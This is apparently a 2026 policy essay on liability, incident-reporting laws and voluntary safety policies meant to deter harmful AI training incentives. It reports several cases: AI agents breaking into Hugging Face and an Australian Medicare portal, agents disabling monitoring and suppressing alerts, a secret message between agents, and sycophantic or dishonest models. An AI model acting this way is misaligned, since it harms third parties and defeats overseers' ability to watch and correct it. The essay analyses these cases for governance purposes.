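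Weil divides the $100m of expected catastrophic harm by the 10% chance of an accident to get punitive damages of $1bn. The Hugging Face attack fits the example unusually well, since better monitoring would have reduced the risk of both the actual incident and a much worse one. But a court can award damages only if a victim sues. A possible $1bn award would give victims a strong reason to sue, though some might still prefer to stay on good terms with a large AI company.

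The last three rows correspond to the main objections. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe with any confidence. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, while other experts consider the danger remote, so two juries' awards could differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same judgment, at least implicitly. That is true, but a regulator can revise its estimate and apply it to every company, whereas each jury would make its own after hearing about a recent accident.

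Constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court set the usual ceiling on punitive awards at about nine times the compensation, and the award in the example is 50 times. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10m in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), however, the Court explained that this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. A punitive award to Hugging Face might therefore have reflected the danger to its own business, but probably not the danger to everyone else.

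State law is also an obstacle. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and a company owes them only if a senior person took part in the wrong or approved it. An on-call engineer's advice to let a test continue would not normally qualify. Weil accepts that the punitive damages he proposes would have to be available without malice or recklessness, which would require changing the law. A legislature could make that change but could not override the constitutional limits.

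Weil has a better answer to the objection that developers could not pay. The damages he proposes would be due after accidents that leave the company and the courts intact, and he would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their systems become more dangerous. He concedes that the approach would fail if a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, a danger that approval rules would have to address.

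### Prosecuting the company

A criminal case doesn't need a victim who is willing to sue, and the punishment doesn't have to depend on how much was lost. Since 1909, American courts have convicted companies for crimes that employees commit at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. But that rule requires a guilty employee, so if software carries out the act and no employee intended it, there may be no crime to attribute to the company.

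To get round this, Mihailis Diamantis argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that the law should treat an algorithm as a company's employee when the company has substantial control over it and seeks to benefit from its work. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers for its own research, so it would have trouble denying that it sought to benefit. It might dispute that it had substantial control, because the agents had escaped their restrictions, but companies would have less reason to keep control of their agents if losing it freed them from liability. Prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge or intent, which hacking offences generally require.

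British law avoids much of that difficulty with offences of failing to prevent a crime. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Under a similar offence for AI agents, a company would be guilty if its agent gained unauthorised access to a system, unless it had reasonable monitoring. A trial over the Hugging Face attack would then focus on why the monitor was off and why the run continued after June 27. The offence could also cover reward design if reasonable procedures included checking whether training had reinforced cheating.

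Fines would still fall on shareholders, and prosecutors hesitate to seek convictions of large companies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later. Since the collapse, prosecutors have often preferred settlements. They charged Boeing with fraud in 2021 for misleading regulators about the 737 MAX, but the case ended in 2025 without a conviction. Prosecutors could be similarly cautious with an AI developer that governments and other companies depend on.

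### Insurers as regulators

Weil's insurance requirement would work best if insurers charged careless developers more or refused to cover them. There are precedents for insurers supervising their customers' precautions. Boiler insurers in nineteenth-century America sent inspectors to customers' factories, and after losses to ransomware rose around 2020, many cyber insurers required customers to use a second login step. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes control risk better than the state, because they collect detailed information and lose money when they misjudge it.

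Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). If an insurer pays for safety research, its competitors may use the results for free, and it can often protect itself more cheaply by raising prices or excluding a risk. The record of directors' insurance supports their view, since insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. There is also no claims history for autonomous agents, whereas boiler and ransomware insurers had plenty of past claims to learn from.

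Insurers have been cautious about AI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300m would pay less than a third of the award in the example. The following month the newspaper reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

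Anthropic gave investors a starker warning in an amended filing two days before the non-profits sued. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the company's phrase "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" and summarises Anthropic as saying that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. Companies list even remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' suits, so the warning is not a forecast. But it casts doubt on relying on private insurance for the largest harms. If the law required full cover and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

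In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer. Developers would pay a compulsory fee based on the risk they create, as estimated by a survey of experts that includes the developers. The fee is close to Shavell's charge for expected harm. In the example, the careless developer would owe about $100m a year for the risk of catastrophe and could avoid the fee by spending $30m on monitoring. The estimate would be as uncertain as a jury's, but the developer would have a reason to act before any accident, whether or not a victim ever sued.

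## Duties to report failures in California, New York and the EU

Trout's fee would depend on an estimate of the risk each developer creates, which outsiders can hardly make without knowing how often the developer's systems fail. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain failures to a public authority. This duty could also deter harmful reward choices if a company expects its report to lead to investigations, lawsuits or bad publicity. The deterrent effect depends on which failures the laws cover and who reads the reports.

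### Who must report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Its reporting rules come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act has a short provision requiring developers to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets out how developers that sign it will comply.

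| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
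| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| What the public learns | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No duty to publish the reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

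California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows only 72 hours, starting once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline is also harder to delay, because a developer cannot gain time by leaving its inquiry unfinished.

Both states impose the duty on every developer of such a model but allow penalties only against those with annual revenue above $500m. A start-up that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law but owes no civil penalty under it. A $1m penalty in California is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be penalised. The European maximum for a company with $20bn in revenue is $600m.

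Suppose that company finds an incident and expects an honest report to cost it $20m in investigations and lost customers. A $1m penalty would not make reporting cheaper than hiding the incident, even if regulators were certain to discover it. A 5% chance of a $600m fine would, because its expected cost is $30m. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, but a company that hides an incident also risks lawsuits over misleading statements.

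### Whether flattery or a break-in counts

The table applies the definitions to a sycophantic update like OpenAI's and to an agent that enters another organisation's computers without permission.

| Clause | Sycophantic update | Agent's break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its internal numbers) that results in death or injury | No | Only if the agent reaches such weights and someone is hurt |
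| California and New York: harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because flattery is not a listed cause | Only with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage |
| California and New York: loss of control causing death or injury | Doubtful | Only if someone is hurt |
| California and New York: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls | No, because it misleads users | Possibly |
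| EU: death or serious harm to health | Yes, if the update contributed to it | Only if someone is hurt |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | No | Probably |

SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause covers harms very different from those in the ChatGPT suits. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human supervision. A chatbot that flattered a hundred people into giving up their medication would have done none of these things, and a court might not treat a hundred conversations as one incident.

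A grieving family might argue instead that a model encouraging suicide was out of its developer's control. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so the argument has some chance. But it is weaker for OpenAI's April 2025 model, which behaved in ways its training had rewarded and which the company could withdraw within days.

European law covers flattery better because the AI Act counts incidents that lead even indirectly to death or serious harm to health. Under the Code, a developer has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious physical or mental harm, starting when it learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. But the duty to report depends on the injury, so a developer would not have to report an update that made millions of people slightly more confident in bad decisions.

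From July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts could reveal a rise in distressed users after an update, but the operator would not have to explain what behavior it had rewarded in training.

In California and New York, whether a developer must report a break-in depends mainly on the deception clause, the only one that does not require anyone to have suffered harm. The clause applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It exempts tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption probably would not apply. It is less clear that the agents' secret message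 board amounted to deception.

Another OpenAI finding fits the clause better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. That could be a critical safety incident even if the agents never left the company's network, while a damaging intrusion into a third party's system might not be.

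Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This was a change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of the current law. But a duty to monitor would not by itself make every intrusion reportable.

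The EU Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 19 or 20, so its report would have been due on July 25 at the latest. But the Code gives priority to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cybersecurity. A break-in that caused no serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or protected rights might therefore fall outside that definition. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* also lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

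The other complication is that the Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, and one of the two models in the attack was for research only. The Code refers to the "entire model lifecycle", which suggests that tests before a release count, but it is less clear whether a model that never reaches the market is covered. SB 53 avoids this problem because its definition depends on the computing power used in training, not on whether the developer releases the model.

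### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during a test entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read statistics that were not public. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing earlier incidents because of the Hugging Face attack. It informed the government on September 10, 84 days after the access, by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The company said the model had not seen personal health records.

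Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 and said the company's response "was not good enough". He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical counterparts.

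OpenAI made its discovery in August and then waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on the exact date. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the Code's five-day deadline. It could have met California's only if it made the discovery on or after August 26.

These comparisons are hypothetical, because the breach probably did not have to be reported under any of the three laws. Nobody was hurt, and the statistics were not sensitive. Even if it had, the report would have gone to a regulator in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of the three laws generally requires a developer to notify the owner of a system that its model has entered. Data-breach laws require companies to notify the people affected, but usually only when personal information is involved.

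OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about a later intrusion. Kwon said the company now informs those affected before it fully understands an incident. No reporting law required this change, and embarrassment is enough to explain it. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A company may prefer a fixed deadline to being criticised for the one it chose, especially if its competitors must meet the same deadline.

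### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by late November 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards described in its published safety framework. OpenAI denied the accusation. The complaint concerned SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks, not the duty to report incidents.

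California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack grew into a broader one. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI, alongside general monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. The first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, does not cite SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim. SB 53 provides only civil penalties for a failure to report, while the state also wants court-ordered safeguards.

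The attorney general's office also said it did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times. If so, the state had not obtained the information it wanted about the year's best-known AI incident through the reporting duty.

Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that combines incidents and omits names. Because the law covers so few developers, officials may also have to leave out a good deal of detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

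### What happens when failures become public

The best evidence that disclosure deters harm comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about inspections that led to penalties above a cutoff, generally $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared the effects of cases just above the cutoff with those just below it. Employers on either side of the cutoff were similar, so any difference in how neighbouring employers later behaved probably came from the publicity.

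After OSHA named a workplace in a press release, others in the same sector within five kilometres had fewer injuries and 73% fewer violations at later inspections. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This is strong evidence of deterrence, because the workplaces that improved were not the ones named. Johnson's results suggest that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their workers. AI developers might respond to that pressure too, since their researchers can easily find other jobs.

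Evidence from mining suggests that where information appears can affect safety. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made listed companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published them. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, before and after the change. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that companies gave up some productivity to make their mines safer.

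An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine had killed 29 miners a few months before the law passed. Both groups of mines then faced closer attention, but large listed owners may have reacted more strongly to the disaster itself, so the rule may not explain the whole effect. Christensen and his co-authors think the rule probably worked by making people more aware of safety, since it revealed little new information.

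The gain was smaller for data breaches. American states passed notification laws in different years, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 across states with and without such laws. Their paper, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), found that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Some of that reduction may have come from customers who froze their accounts after receiving a notice, not from companies that improved their security. But a notice can also make victims more likely to recognise and report a theft, which would hide part of the benefit.

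In all three cases the information reached people who could respond to it, such as workers, investors and customers. The new AI laws require developers to report incidents to officials, and largely keep those reports from everyone else. The studies therefore support publishing incidents much more than confidential reporting, which can deter only if officials investigate, impose penalties or demand changes. A detailed public report could teach attackers how to exploit a model, but regulators could publish a short account without the technical details, much as OSHA's press releases name the employer and the violation. Lawmakers could also copy the mining rule and make listed developers such as Anthropic include critical safety incidents in their financial reports.

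### The incentive not to look

A company only has to report the incidents it discovers. OpenAI said that its search for past misconduct by its agents covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Two days of that search cost as much as the largest penalty California can impose for one unreported incident, and the findings led to a series of public apologies and more bad press for the company. A developer that saw this might keep fewer records and run fewer searches.

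Hospitals have responded to disclosure in a similar way. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that surgeons and hospitals then chose healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. A developer might likewise avoid the tests most likely to reveal a problem. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues cite research in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance.

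The EU Code tries to counter this by requiring signatories to monitor press and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report problems. This would help signatories learn of injuries to chatbot users, whose families often go to the press, but it would not have helped with the Medicare breach, which nobody outside OpenAI had noticed.

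### Protection for companies that report promptly

Regulators can also reduce the penalties that follow an honest report. The United States has done this in aviation since 1976. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can send a report to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. If the pilot files within 10 days and the case involves no crime or accident, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source.

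Some evidence suggests that such arrangements work for companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for a violation if a company finds it, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. These companies volunteered, so they may have been more conscientious from the start.

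The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice. SB 53 keeps reports confidential but does not reduce penalties for developers that report promptly. A state could waive its own penalties for those developers and still let victims sue for damages. Developers would then have less reason to hide an incident, and victims would lose nothing. Full immunity would encourage more reports but remove the deterrent effect of damages.

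### Protection for employees

Even if a company decides not to look for failures, its employees may already know about them and can disclose them. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 quoted the *Right to Warn* letter from AI developers' staff. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, but SB 53 included whistleblower protections the following year.

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel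 and normally share its complaints with officers and directors every quarter. This strengthens the oversight duty, because a director who has received a complaint cannot easily claim ignorance.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The text does not mention contractors or former staff, or protect disclosures to journalists. An engineer who warned that a new approval signal was making a model flatter its users would probably not be protected, because flattery poses no catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken a law.

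New York's act has no whistleblower section, although the state's labour law protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health or safety. In the EU, staff who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026. The Code treats a policy against retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture, along with pay and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. SB 53 makes no such link between staff incentives and model safety.

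Protection from dismissal may not persuade employees to report failures if their careers and shares depend on the company. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often collect a share of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. The gap suggests that rewards matter, although health care differs from other industries in many other ways. SB 53 lets an employee who wins in court recover legal fees but offers no reward.

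### Records of what a model was rewarded for

A duty to record training choices applies even if nobody has discovered an incident. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the reward functions, which are the rules that determine a model's score. Developers would also report near misses, in which a failure could have caused harm but did not. Competitors would learn about risks and safeguards only if they also contributed information, and they would not see commercially sensitive details of training. Officials could use the reports to notice that several companies had begun to reward user approval more heavily, even if none of them had an incident to report.

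The incident reports required in California and New York need to contain little of this. A developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use. The EU Code calls for a root cause analysis that covers the harmful outputs and the factors that contributed to them. An honest analysis of a death linked to flattery would have to discuss the reward signal.

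European law goes further. An annex to the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the main design choices in training, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The AI Office can ask for this record at any time. If the rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have needed to be able to explain why it added users' thumbs-up clicks to the training of GPT-4o, whether or not the update hurt anyone. A developer could write only that its model is optimised for helpfulness, so the record will be useful only if officials ask for the weights and the test results behind them.

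## Voluntary safety policies at AI developers

Several AI developers published safety rules for themselves before any law required them to. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, so its record is the best evidence of how a company treats a promise that becomes hard to keep.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a capability threshold with the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place.

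| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
| 2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be much use | Tests for signs of level 3; protection against opportunistic thieves |
| 3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself | Security that defeats criminals and makes theft costly for states; no release until expert testers fail to extract catastrophic help |
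| 4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained a level 3 model | To be defined |

Anthropic had to have the security measures ready before it trained a level 3 model, and the protections against misuse ready before it released one. If either was not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic committed to testing a model each time its effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It intended the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the test would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but Anthropic would test it again at 396, where it would fail while still well short of 600.

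Anthropic's board could change the company's safety policy after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards a catastrophe. In a footnote, it ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse, writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

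Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls in the first year of its safety policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal in every case. The next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes are defensible, since rushed tests can be poor and nobody could measure the margin reliably. But a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule, which a defendant in court cannot do. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed a three-day delay that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

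### What version 3.0 made conditional

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and most of its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors.

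| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

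The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The first promise will rarely apply while several developers are closely matched, and the second stops applying if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition is met.

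In exchange, the company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals, which it grades itself. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks anyway, an argument the 2023 footnote had rejected, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

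Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels on its own. The research organisation RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible".

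The main argument is that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to influence the outcome. In an invented example, two developers each decide whether to delay a risky model. Each would pay $5bn to remove the danger, which disappears only if both delay. The table gives one company's total gain, including the $5bn if both delay.

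| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | $13bn | $3bn |
| Company releases | $14bn | $10bn |

Each company earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and gain $10bn each. If both delayed, each would gain $13bn. An unconditional promise to delay costs a company $7bn if its rival releases. A promise to delay only if the rival also delays avoids that cost, because the company can release if its rival does. If both make the conditional promise, each could still gain $1bn more by breaking it, but even a modest penalty could remove that incentive. Anthropic's new promises are conditional in this way, but no competitor has to match them and nobody imposes a penalty for breaking them.

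The example assumes that one company's delay achieves nothing by itself. That may be roughly true of a race towards very powerful AI. But it is false for a chatbot that flatters its users or an agent that breaks into other people's computers, because a developer that corrects its own rewards protects its users and potential victims whatever its rivals do. Competition is therefore little excuse for the harmful incentive design that developers control most directly.

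### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Gallagher makes the critics' case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. She argues that companies set aside voluntary commitments that conflict with releasing a model, and cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

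Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers in the comments disputed whether the earlier promise had been unilateral. Anthropic's earlier statements support those who said it was. The company said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 response to a British government initiative, that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, and it called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

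Anthropic announced the change publicly. But a promise deters future executives only if they expect it to bind them, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest.

Gallagher also quotes Karnofsky as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Still, if reaching a threshold would automatically halt a company's main business, the people who run the tests have a reason to find that the model falls short of it. Wells Fargo's managers had a similar reason to treat dismissals for misconduct as good news. Having the tests run by someone who loses nothing from a pause would reduce the pressure without weakening the company's promise to pause.

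The old policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. The company says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical questions to comply with level 3, and it turned on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and some competitors have built similar ones. However, Anthropic itself considered the cost of the level 3 safeguards reasonable, so there is evidence that the policy led the company to take affordable measures, but none that it could make the company accept a commercially painful pause.

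### How staff can report a breach

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets any employee report a suspected breach, anonymously or by name. Staff can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those that prove unfounded. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but it may decide whether to tell the public.

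This covers more people than SB 53, which protects only staff who work on critical safety risks. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's exit agreements might have. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers check only procedure, so they could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without judging whether its conclusions were right.

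If a breach is confirmed, Anthropic promises only "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Its policy does not mention cancelling anyone's pay. Version 3.0 also left staff with fewer possible breaches to report, because Anthropic withdrew earlier promises and calls its new safety goals public targets, not hard commitments.

### Thresholds at xAI, Google and OpenAI

Among the major developers, xAI set the threshold most closely related to sycophancy. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that first asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding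 models do.

In November xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time, a rate within the company's limit. xAI's documentation gave 43% for the earlier Grok 4, and reported that sycophancy had risen from 7% to 19%. A limit deters only behaviour above it, and xAI had set this one just above its main model's existing rate of lying, so the company could make its model less honest and more flattering without breaking its rule.

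OpenAI made competition an explicit ground for relaxing its rules ten months before Anthropic did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. The announcement would let outsiders see that OpenAI had used the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the other conditions.

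OpenAI similarly interpreted its own policy in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which critics say should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Under that interpretation, the safeguards depended on an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure.

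Google promises to run new safety tests when an update materially improves a model. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the tests on the older model still applied, then said that Google had run additional tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is plausible but unproven, and no independent body had the authority to check before the release.

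### Promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, report their models' limitations and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

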